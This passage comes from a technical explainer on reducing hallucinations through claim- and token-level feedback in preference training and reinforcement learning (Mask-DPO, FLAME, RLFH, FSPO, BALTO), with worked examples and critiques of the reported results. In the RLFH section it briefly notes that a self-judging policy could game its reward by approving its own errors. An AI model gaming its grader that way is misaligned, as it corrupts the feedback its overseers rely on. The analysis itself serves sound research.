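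The match between the claim "Alan Turing was born in 1911" and the original sentence covers every word of the claim and skips "London", which is correct. But the match doesn't identify "1911" as the wrong word, because it also includes "Alan Turing was born".

Matching also becomes less reliable when the claim and the answer use different words. The claim "Turing graduated in 1933" comes mainly from the second sentence of "Turing went to Cambridge in 1931. He graduated two years later." It shares only "graduated" with that sentence, but shares "Turing" and "in" with the first. A program that looked for the sentence with the most words in common would choose the first, which is true. Recording which sentence each claim came from avoids that mistake, but the program would still have to find the wrong word, "two".

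BALTO, by Li and colleagues, instead has the verifier use its reasoning about each false claim to pick out the smallest wrong part, which can be a name, number, date, attribute or relation. Tokens in that part get the label "hallucinated", even if they also belong to a supported claim. All other tokens in supported claims get the label "faithful". The remaining tokens are neutral, including harmless words that appear only in false claims.

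In the Turing sentence, the six words from "Alan" to "London" are faithful because of the claim about London. "1911" is hallucinated, and the second "in" is neutral.

When the verifier can't isolate the wrong part of a claim, Li and colleagues mark the whole claim as hallucinated. In the Turing sentence, this would mark "Alan Turing was born", the second "in" and "1911" as hallucinated, because that label overrides the faithful one. Only "in London" would remain faithful. Li and colleagues call this fallback conservative, but here it would mark six words when only one is wrong. It is also most likely to apply to errors with no obvious location, such as a wrong relation between two correct names.

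### How errors add up between the stages

Li and colleagues had people check BALTO's verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 90 samples, 30 from each of their three datasets. The check covered each stage separately.

| Stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims to be hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only false claims that the verifier correctly identified. It leaves out false claims that the verifier never extracted or wrongly accepted, and true claims that the verifier wrongly rejected.

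To mark a wrong token, the verifier has to extract the claim, reject it and locate the error in the text. If the stages fail independently, and false claims are as easy to extract as true ones, it would succeed at all three about 74% of the time (0.888 × 0.924 × 0.898). Roughly a quarter of the wrong tokens would go unmarked, even though each stage fails at most about 11% of the time.

The verifier's precision is 81.3%, so nearly one in five claims it rejects is actually supported, and every token it marks in those claims is a false alarm. If it marks as many tokens in a supported claim as in an unsupported one, about 77% of the tokens it marks are really wrong (0.813 × 0.946).

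The share of marked words that are wrong could be much lower, because a wrongly rejected claim has no wrong part to find and the fallback may mark all of it. If the verifier marks six words in each wrongly rejected claim, as in the Turing sentence, and one word in each false claim, only about 40% of the marked words would be wrong. This is a pessimistic case, since a verifier that rejects a true claim may well single out one name or number.

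The human check can't show which estimate is closer. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 30 samples per dataset. One of the three datasets consists of financial questions full of figures, where the wrong part is often a single number. Li and colleagues expect more mistakes with implicit claims, ambiguous evidence and reasoning that depends on distant parts of a text.

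## How can preference training use sentence-level labels?

Preference training with DPO can use labels on claims and sentences with little compute, because a verifier checks a fixed set of answers before training starts. Researchers first used the labels only to decide which of two answers was better. Later methods also use them in the loss, so that training doesn't make a true sentence less likely just because it appears in the worse answer.

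### Ranking answers by their share of true claims

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. They used FActScore to estimate the share of supported claims in each biography. For every two biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share became the preferred answer. They used the resulting pairs, up to 45 per person, for DPO.

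Biographies from the resulting Llama-2 model contained an average of 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 incorrect ones, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 for a version trained only by imitation. Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to choose the pairs and to measure the result, so they also hired people to count the errors made by a Llama-1 version. By that human count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85%.

Another variant needed no Wikipedia articles. It turned each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Alan Turing born?", and had a model answer it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of the 20 answers that gave the most common answer. This reduced errors about as much on the Llama-2 biographies, but correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.3. A method like this can't catch an error that the model makes consistently.

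*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a general assistant, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. It paired the best and worst of several sampled answers, but only for instructions that called for facts. Training on these pairs alone made the model more helpful, but less so than training on pairs ranked by helpfulness. Its win rate against a model trained on the helpfulness pairs rose from 27% to 41%, where 50% would be a tie. Lin and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of pairs and also changed the earlier imitation training. The final model won 51% of comparisons and raised FActScore on biographies from 42.3 to 47.9.

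Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained these models in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* The gain in factuality held up, but the win rate was only 37.7%. They had to replace reward models and a judge that were no longer available or had never been released, which may explain part of the difference.

Chen and colleagues point out that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO on pairs like these can also teach a model to write much shorter answers. To prevent this, they matched the two answers in each pair for length.

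### Why the preferred answer should come from the model itself

Training a model to prefer answers written with retrieved documents can make its own answers less accurate. In a pilot study by Lin and colleagues, biographies that the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 wrote from memory had a FActScore of 39.1, compared with 55.4 for those it wrote with retrieved documents. Training the model to prefer the biographies written with documents over those written from memory lowered its score to 23.5. Training it on pairs chosen by FActScore from its own biographies raised the score from 39.1 to 41.6.

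Gu and colleagues found the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while developing Mask-DPO. When the model generated the preferred answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, training lowered its share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 39.4% and lengthened its answers from about five sentences to more than twelve. Training on pairs sampled from a different model, InternLM2, raised the share to 59.4%, compared with 77.5% for pairs sampled from the model itself.

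Lin and colleagues suggest that the documents contained facts the model didn't know. Training on those answers taught it to produce unfamiliar details, which it had to invent when no document was available. Pairs from the model's own answers avoid this because they favor statements the model can already produce.

### What plain DPO does to a mixed answer

Pairs from the model's own answers still mix true and false sentences, and plain DPO doesn't distinguish between them. Splitting its loss by sentence shows how it treats each one. For sentence $s_i$ of the preferred answer, let

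$$u_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})},$$

and let $v_j$ be the same quantity for sentence $j$ of the rejected answer. A positive value means that training has made the sentence more probable. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big(\sum_i u_i - \sum_j v_j\Big).$$

Its derivative is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ with respect to each $u_i$ and $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ with respect to each $v_j$. The magnitude is therefore the same for every sentence, whether it is true or false.

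Suppose the preferred answer about Turing is "Alan Turing was born in London in 1912. He studied mathematics at King's College, Cambridge. He died in 1956." The rejected answer is "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911. He studied physics at Oxford. He died in 1954." The preferred answer has two correct sentences and the rejected answer has one, so the ranking is right. But Turing died in 1954, so plain DPO makes the wrong year of death more probable and the correct one less probable.

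Pairs like this are common even when the model writes many answers to choose from. On Gu and colleagues' test questions, an average of 76% of the sentences were correct in the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. If the training questions were about as hard, roughly a quarter of the sentences in the preferred answers were false.

### How Mask-DPO leaves sentences out

Mask-DPO keeps the same pairs but removes the misleading sentences from the loss. Gu and colleagues started with 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each question, about 257,000 in total, and ANAH-v2 labeled every sentence.

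Gu and colleagues score each answer by its share of correct sentences, then form a preference pair with the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They discard the pair if the two answers are identical, if the preferred answer has no correct sentences, or if the rejected answer has no hallucinated sentences.

The loss has the same form as before, but the sums cover only some of the sentences:

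$$m_{\mathrm{mask}} = \beta\Big(\sum_{i\,:\,\text{correct}} u_i \;-\; \sum_{j\,:\,\text{hallucinated}} v_j\Big).$$

The table shows how this changes the Turing example. The last column gives made-up values of $u_i$ and $v_j$ partway through training with plain DPO.

| Answer | Sentence | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Born in London in 1912 | Up | Up | +0.4 |
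| Preferred | Studied mathematics at Cambridge | Up | Up | +0.3 |
| Preferred | Died in 1956 (false) | Up | Left out | +0.5 |
| Rejected | Born in London in 1911 (false) | Down | Down | −0.6 |
| Rejected | Studied physics at Oxford (false) | Down | Down | −0.5 |
| Rejected | Died in 1954 | Down | Left out | −0.7 |

With these values, the plain DPO sum is 1.2 − (−1.8) = 3.0, and the masked sum is 0.7 − (−1.1) = 1.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the losses are 0.55 and 0.61. The plain loss is lower only because it also rewards the changes in the probabilities of the two sentences about Turing's death. After those changes, the model would be about 1.6 times as likely as before training to write that he died in 1956, and half as likely to write that he died in 1954.

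Mask-DPO also doesn't correct the year of death, because it doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of either sentence. The model learns the right year only if another pair contains it in a preferred answer.

The mask can also add a training signal that plain DPO lacks. If both answers open with the same sentence, its terms cancel under plain DPO, so the model learns nothing from it. With the mask, the sentence counts only in the preferred answer if it is true and only in the rejected answer if it is false, so training makes true opening sentences more probable and false ones less probable.

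However, a label for a whole sentence still covers both right and wrong words. In the Turing pair, the shared words before the year of birth cancel. If the rejected answer began "Turing, a Londoner, was born in 1911", Mask-DPO would lower the probability of the correct word "Londoner" along with that of the wrong year. Gu and colleagues note that their loss would also work with labels for clauses or phrases, which they expect to give better results, but they knew of no suitable annotator.

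Sentences that state no facts cause another problem. Because Gu and colleagues count them as correct, a remark such as "That is a great question" raises an answer's score, and Mask-DPO reinforces it in the preferred answer. Lin and colleagues tried removing such sentences from the score, using a language model to decide which sentences needed checking, but errors per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8. They attribute the increase to that model's mistakes.

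### How much the masks helped

Gu and colleagues tested the models on 177 questions about topics that weren't in the training data. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Measure | Before training | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences, judged by ANAH-v2 | 49.2% | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| Supported claims, judged by FActScore | 19.4% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
| Supported claims per answer (FActScore) | 5.95 | 5.71 | 5.90 |
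| Unsupported claims per answer (FActScore) | 21.29 | 18.98 | 18.59 |

Both judges, ANAH-v2 and FActScore, rank Mask-DPO first, plain DPO second and the untrained model last, but the gaps are larger with ANAH-v2. Mask-DPO scores 28 points higher than the untrained model with ANAH-v2 and 6 points higher with FActScore. It leads plain DPO by 9 points with ANAH-v2 and 2 points with FActScore.

ANAH-v2 had also labeled the training data, which favors the trained models, so Gu and colleagues added FActScore as a check. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because ANAH-v2 labels whole sentences and FActScore scores single claims. Measured with FActScore, the answers after Mask-DPO contained about as many supported claims as before training and 13% fewer unsupported ones. This is a much smaller improvement than the rise from 49.2% to 77.5% suggests.

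The comparison between plain DPO and Mask-DPO is the best evidence of the mask's effect, since everything else stayed the same. According to ANAH-v2, the mask increased correct sentences across the test set from 447 to 548 and reduced incorrect ones from 206 to 161. This fits the argument that plain DPO suppresses true sentences. FActScore shows the same pattern, but the difference is only 0.2 supported claims per answer. The figures are averages of five repetitions without a margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether such a small difference is reliable.

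The source of the labels also mattered. Gu and colleagues trained the model with Tian and colleagues' method, plain DPO with pairs chosen by FActScore, and it scored 56.8% according to ANAH-v2. Plain DPO with pairs chosen by ANAH-v2 scored 68.4%, and it also did slightly better on FActScore's measure, with 23.4% compared with 22.7%. Switching the annotator from FActScore to ANAH-v2 changed the ANAH-v2 score more than adding the mask did, but the mask had the larger effect on the FActScore result.

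None of the training questions asked for biographies, which made biographies a test of how well the method transfers. FActScore was the only judge:

| Model | Supported claims | Supported per answer | Unsupported per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 30.3% | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tian and colleagues' method | 38.0% | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mask-DPO | 39.4% | 12.2 | 15.2 |
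| Llama-3.1-70B, no added training | 40.5% | 23.6 | 31.6 |

After Mask-DPO training, the average biography contained 21 fewer claims, a drop of 43%. About 16 of the missing claims were unsupported and five were supported. If the model had dropped 21 claims at random, about 14 would have been unsupported. The model was therefore somewhat better than chance at dropping unsupported claims, but much of the drop in unsupported claims came from making fewer claims overall.

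The other rows show that the percentage is not very informative on its own. The larger Llama model scored nearly the same as Mask-DPO but produced almost twice as many supported claims. Tian and colleagues' method scored only 1.4 points lower than Mask-DPO and kept nearly all of the supported claims.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether training had harmed other abilities. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.7% to 47.7%, while accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems rose from 84.9% to 86.2%.

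### More topics or more questions

Labeling more answers costs money, so it matters which questions to add. Gu and colleagues compared training sets of equal size that covered either fewer topics with three questions each or all 2,682 topics with fewer questions each. The scores are percentages of correct sentences according to ANAH-v2:

| Training questions | Fewer topics | All topics |
|---|---|---|
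| 2,682 | 65.0 (894 topics) | 69.0 (one question each) |
| 5,364 | 71.6 (1,788 topics) | 73.0 (two questions each) |
| 8,046 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Adding topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics, but the advantage shrank from 4.0 to 1.4 points as the training set grew.

Gu and colleagues propose that a model hallucinates when it mixes up facts about topics that are close together in its memory. Training on one topic would then also help with its neighbors, which would explain why training helps on topics it never covered. They tested this by splitting the training topics into those nearest to the test topics and those farthest away, measuring distance with the model's own internal representations. Training on the near topics gave 73.4%, and training on the far topics gave 68.9%. When they measured distance with a different model's representations, the difference was less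 than one point, about the same as between two random halves.

This supports the idea that closeness in the model's memory matters. But the model could also have learned something simpler, a general habit of leaving out details it was unsure of, which would also carry over to new topics.

In a further test, Gu and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best one according to ANAH-v2. The trained model's best answers scored 94.1%, compared with 81.0% for the untrained model. They conclude that training changed the model's knowledge and didn't merely make its existing good answers more frequent. But ANAH-v2 both picked and graded the answers, and an answer with fewer doubtful details would also score higher, so the result doesn't settle whether the model's knowledge changed.

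### Training on sentences without pairs

*FactAlign* uses sentence labels without comparing two answers. It builds on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. *FactAlign* treats each sentence as a separate answer to a prompt made up of the question and all earlier sentences. It averages the loss over the sentences and adds it to the loss for the whole answer:

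$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}}.$$

Mask-DPO doesn't penalize the false sentence about Turing's death because it appears in the preferred answer. In *FactAlign*, the sentence-level term penalizes it, but the term for the whole answer still raises its probability if the answer counts as good. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the sentence labels count.

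Amatya and colleagues found that the released *FactAlign* model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims. But their own retrained version scored 2.6 points below its baseline. They had left out the general-purpose training data, and *FactAlign*'s own experiment without it also showed no gain, so the sentence-level loss may not be enough without that data.

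They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used for Mask-DPO, with FLAME and *FactAlign*. The share of supported claims in biographies was 35.1% before training, 33.8% after FLAME and 34.3% after *FactAlign*, and neither change was statistically significant. These runs were smaller than the original ones, and Mask-DPO was not among the five methods they tested.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which trains models that describe images, raises an objection to masking. Masking removes a sentence from the loss, but the model still reads it as context for the next sentence, and the choice of context strongly affected results in the paper's experiments. Suppose a preferred answer wrongly says that Turing studied at Oxford and then correctly says that he graduated in 1934. Mask-DPO would teach the model to write the true sentence after the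 false one, which is of little use if training makes the false one rare.

### Correcting an answer instead of ranking it

A person who finds an error can often fix it, and the original and corrected answers then form a preference pair. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this method for a model that answers questions about images. Annotators rewrote only the wrong parts of about 1,400 answers. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, most often to objects, positions and numbers.

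Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected words more weight. They replaced the log-probability of an answer in the DPO loss with

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\gamma = 5$ and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. If 8 of 64 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to about 42%.

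Human reviewers found hallucinations in 74.7% of the original model's answers to 146 test prompts and in 55.5% after the full training. About half of this improvement came from a separate step, training on an existing set of questions and answers about images, which alone reduced the rate to 65.1%. Adding the corrected pairs with plain DPO reduced it to 57.5%, and adding the extra weight reduced it to 55.5%. The last reduction is a difference of three answers, too few to show that the weighting helped.

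The mathematics of DPO would suggest that giving corrected words extra weight has a small effect. A corrected answer matches the original except at the corrections, so the contributions of the shared words cancel or nearly cancel, and most of the training signal already comes from the corrected words. Mask-DPO's pairs consist of two separately written answers with little shared wording, so masking can change the training signal more.

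The corrections also appeared to use annotators' work efficiently. The model hallucinated about as often when trained on 200 corrected answers as when trained on roughly 2,200 human rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. This comparison may favor the corrections partly because they were made to answers from the model that Yu and colleagues were training.

Programs can do some of the annotators' work. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses detectors to find possible hallucinations in summaries of medical notes. The summarizer revises its text in response and is then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs.

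In both cases, the model can check the corrected detail against an image or a document, which a model answering from memory can't do. If an annotator changes Turing's birth year to 1912 and the model doesn't know he was born that year, the correction might encourage guessing, as the document-based answers did in Lin and colleagues' pilot study. Mask-DPO avoids that risk by using only sentences the model wrote, but it can't teach the correct year if none of the 32 answers contains it.

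## How can reinforcement learning reward or penalise single claims and tokens?

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers, so the verifier checks the model's current errors rather than those in a fixed set of answers. The training method must then convert the verifier's verdicts into rewards or advantages for individual tokens. Wu and colleagues put a reward at the end of each sentence or sub-sentence. Later methods use smaller units and differ in how they distribute credit and blame.

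### RLFH: a reward at the end of each claim

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents RLFH, a method in which the policy checks its own answers. The policy answers a question, splits the answer into sentences and the sentences into claims, and compares each claim with Wikipedia passages that a search program retrieves. It labels each claim as correct, correct but hedged, wrong, wrong but hedged, or vague if the passages don't settle it. It also rates each claim's usefulness from 1 to 5.

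The token that ends the claim receives the reward

$$r_{\text{truth}} = f(\text{verdict}) \times |g(\text{usefulness})|.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $f$ is 0.2 for a correct claim, −1.8 for a vague one and −2.2 for a wrong one. A claim with a usefulness rating of 3 has $g = 0.8$. Each sentence also earns a reward for the usefulness of its claims, whether they are true or not:

$$r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\log\Big(1 + \max\big(-0.9,\; \textstyle\sum g\big)\Big).$$

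Suppose the policy gives both claims in "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911" a rating of 3. "London" then receives +0.16, "1911" receives −1.76, and the sentence receives 1.15 for usefulness, so the total reward is −0.45. If the policy had stopped after "London", the total would have been 0.87.

These weights determine how sure the policy should be before it adds a detail. Adding a year raises the usefulness reward by 0.44, then earns another 0.16 if the year is right or loses 1.76 if it is wrong. Adding it therefore raises the expected reward only when the year has at least a 69% chance of being right. Without the usefulness reward, the threshold would be 92%. Vague claims are penalised nearly as much as wrong ones, so training also discourages true facts that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

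Wen and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They tested the model on other HotpotQA questions and on biographies, which it hadn't trained on. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the answers with the FActScore method.

They also ran the comparison that was missing from Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment. They kept the feedback the same and changed only where the policy received it:

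| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA score | Correct claims per HotpotQA answer | Biography score | Biographies answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 4.6 | 0.487 | 84% |
| One reward per answer | 0.67 | 3.6 | 0.516 | 88% |
| Rewards per sentence | 0.70 | 5.3 | 0.520 | 92% |
| Rewards per claim | 0.71 | 6.2 | 0.558 | 79% |

Rewards per claim gave the highest score on both tests. On HotpotQA, the model answered almost every question in all four cases, and the claim-level version also stated the most correct facts. This is good evidence that it matters where a reward is applied, although the paper gives no margins of error. The differences were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B. Its average score over three test sets was 0.638 before training and 0.651, 0.655 and 0.668 after the three kinds of training.

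The biography result is harder to interpret because the model trained on claim-level rewards declined to write about more people. FActScore normally ignores refusals, so a model can raise its score by skipping people it knows little about. The share of biographies the model wrote fell by five percentage points. Even if the missing biographies had been entirely false, dropping them would have raised the score only from 0.487 to about 0.52, so the rest of the gain to 0.558 must come from the biographies it still wrote. These averaged 17.3 correct and 11.0 incorrect claims, compared with 17.6 and 12.5 before training.

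A policy that judges itself could increase its reward by judging leniently, and Wen and colleagues warn that it may approve its own errors. In their experiments, Llama's average score was 0.686 when it judged itself and 0.675 when a frozen copy of it was the judge, but the frozen copy gave a better result on biographies (0.575). With a frozen Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, biographies scored 0.571 but contained only 6.8 correct claims each. Leniency doesn't seem to have harmed this short training run, but the experiment is weak evidence about longer ones.

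### FSPO: checking each step of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, but developers often reward them only for the answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

The FSPO method has the policy write eight answers to each question. A classifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check." An answer's reward is the average of its sentence scores, plus 1 if the final result is correct. GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per answer, and FSPO then reverses the sign of that advantage for some sentences.

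With the advantages from the earlier example of eight Turing biographies, +1.29 for a good answer and −0.77 for a bad one, the tokens of each sentence would receive:

| Sentence | In the good answer | In the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| Neither | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Contradicted | −1.29 | −0.77 |

Supported steps now receive a reward even if the answer fails, and contradicted steps receive a penalty even if the answer succeeds. But the size of the advantage still comes from the whole answer, so a false sentence receives almost no penalty in an average answer and a large one in an unusually good answer. The penalty also applies to every token in a false sentence, including the correct ones.

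Li and Ng argue that a checked sentence always gets a training signal, even when the final answer is wrong. Their formula doesn't quite guarantee this, because changing the sign of a zero advantage leaves it at zero. Exact zeros should be rare, though, because eight answers with the wrong final result usually have different sentence scores and therefore different rewards.

The training data consisted of 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems, which had ordinary rewards for the final answer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

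Much of that improvement may have come from reinforcement learning in general, since the comparison is with a model that had received none. The comparison with GRPO on the same data is a better test. FSPO did better than GRPO both when GRPO used only final-answer rewards and when the sentence scores were added to those rewards. The second result is evidence for the sign changes, because both methods used the same sentence scores. But Li and Ng report it for only one model and two benchmarks, and neither benchmark counts the false claims in a long answer. In HaluEval-QA, a model chooses which of two answers is correct, so guessing would score about 50%. Several of the other models in the study scored below 30%, which suggests that part of the difficulty was giving an answer in the required form.

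### BALTO: equal amounts of credit and blame

BALTO sets token advantages directly, without a score for the whole answer. Its verifier labels tokens as wrong, supported or neutral, using the projection described earlier. If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ supported ones, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong,}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it is supported,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is neutral.}\end{cases}$$

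In the 500-token answer with 14 wrong and 186 supported tokens, each supported token receives 14/186, or about 0.075:

| Tokens | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 14 | −1 | −14 |
| In supported claims | 186 | +0.075 | +14 |
| Nothing checkable | 300 | 0 | 0 |

One score of −1 for the whole answer would have put a total of −186 on the supported tokens, whereas BALTO gives them a total of +14. Li and colleagues made the total reward equal in size to the total penalty because penalties alone could teach the model to say less, and a fixed reward for every supported token could teach it to pad its answers with safe facts. An answer without errors has no penalty to match, so it gets no reward, however informative it is.

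Li and colleagues describe this as moving probability from false to supported content, which is only indirectly true. The update balances the weights, but the probability that "1911" loses goes to other words at the same position. The positive advantages separately raise the probability of "Cambridge" in the next sentence.

### Does BALTO make training less noisy?

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the variance of the update, which measures how much it varies by chance. They assume that every token's gradient has the same variance $\sigma_g^2$ and that the average correlation between tokens isn't negative. For answers of $T$ tokens, the variance with a pass-or-fail GRPO reward is then at least $T\sigma_g^2$, while BALTO's is at most $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]\,\sigma_g^2$. BALTO is therefore certain to have the lower variance if

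$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T.$$

If every 500-token answer has 14 wrong tokens, the left side is 4 × 196 = 784 and the condition fails. With nine wrong tokens, close to the median share in the pilot study, the left side is 4 × 81 = 324 and the condition holds. At this length, the condition holds for up to 11 wrong tokens per answer. A low percentage of wrong tokens isn't enough, because the left side grows with the square of the number of wrong tokens. At a constant 2.8%, the condition fails for any answer longer than about 320 tokens.

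BALTO can be less noisy than GRPO even when the condition fails, because the bound allows for the worst possible pattern of correlations. If the gradients of different tokens were uncorrelated, BALTO's variance in the example with 14 wrong tokens would be about $15\sigma_g^2$, compared with $500\sigma_g^2$ for GRPO.

The theorem also doesn't cover the whole training procedure. It compares sums over tokens, but GRPO divides its sum by the length of the answer (500 tokens in the example), and BALTO divides by the number of wrong and supported tokens (200). With these divisions, the guarantee would hold for at most four wrong tokens, so it would also fail at nine. If gradients are uncorrelated, BALTO would still have about a fifth of GRPO's variance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that division and clipping need separate treatment, and that the theorem leaves out variation between answers with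 different rewards and labels. They call it motivation for the method, not a tight guarantee.

Lower variance helps only if the noise in the update shrinks more than the useful part. Multiplying every advantage by 0.1 would reduce the variance a hundredfold without teaching the model anything more. In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the methods that score whole answers. This fits the theory, but smaller gradients alone don't show that the updates point in a better direction.

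A second theorem covers very weak and very strong models. When almost every answer contains an error, GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward gets hardly any signal, while BALTO can still use every wrong token. This advantage matters because hallucinated answers were so common in the pilot study. The theorem also states that GRPO's penalty for a rare failure grows without limit as the model approaches perfection. In practice, the group size limits the penalty. With eight answers, the largest penalty is about −2.65, when one answer fails and seven pass.

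### What BALTO changed

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, RAGTruth and ConFiQA, three datasets that supply the source text. ConFiQA contains passages altered to contradict real-world facts, so a faithful answer must repeat the altered version.

Each cell in the table gives three percentages. The first is faithfulness, the share of answers without a false claim. The second is informativeness, the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The third is the combined score, the product of the first two. The untrained model's informativeness is 100% by definition.

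| Training | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 |
| GRPO, share of true claims | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 |
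| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 |
| GRPO, share of true claims | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 |
| FSPO | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 |
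| BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in all six cases and the highest combined score of any training method. The combined score is the paper's measure of overall quality, and every training method lowered it for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on two of the three datasets. The untrained model scored 62.2 on RAGTruth and 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval, compared with 53.3 and 37.3 after training with BALTO.

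However, the measure can penalise a trained model for removing a false claim. If the untrained model's answer had ten claims and the trained model drops one false claim and keeps nine true ones, the new answer counts as uninformative because it has fewer claims. The combined score also multiplies two averages, so it isn't the share of answers that are both faithful and informative.

The most useful comparison for BALTO is with GRPO rewarded for the share of true claims, because it uses the same claims and verdicts but ignores where the errors are. BALTO's faithfulness was higher by 0.8 to 11.0 points, and its combined score by 2.1 to 13.5. Token-level credit therefore helped in every case, but sometimes very little, and the paper reports no margins of error. For Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, replacing a pass-or-fail score with the share of true claims raised the combined score more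 than then switching to BALTO did.

The verifier that supplied the labels in training also scored the results, but two other measures don't depend on it. The first is a simple program that looks for the expected answer in ConFiQA responses. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 70.6% before training to 80.2% after BALTO. In the second, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared answers in pairs and usually rated BALTO's above those of the other reinforcement learning methods. The exception was Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, where it rated the answers from GRPO with the share of true claims as the reward higher 57.7% of the time.

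Li and colleagues ran the same faithfulness check on Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger commercial model, without training it. It scored 92.9 on ConFiQA, 96.3 on RAGTruth and 96.8 on FinLLM-Eval. The trained Qwen3-8B scored higher on ConFiQA and RAGTruth but lower on FinLLM-Eval.

### How much should a true token earn?

Li and colleagues tested the balancing rule by replacing it with a fixed advantage for each supported token in Qwen3-8B's answers, while keeping the penalty of −1 for wrong tokens. The first number in each cell is faithfulness and the second is informativeness.

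| Advantage of a supported token | Total credit in the 500-token example | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced ($N^-/N^+$) | +14 | 97.5 / 96.2 | 92.5 / 57.9 | 98.4 / 71.1 |
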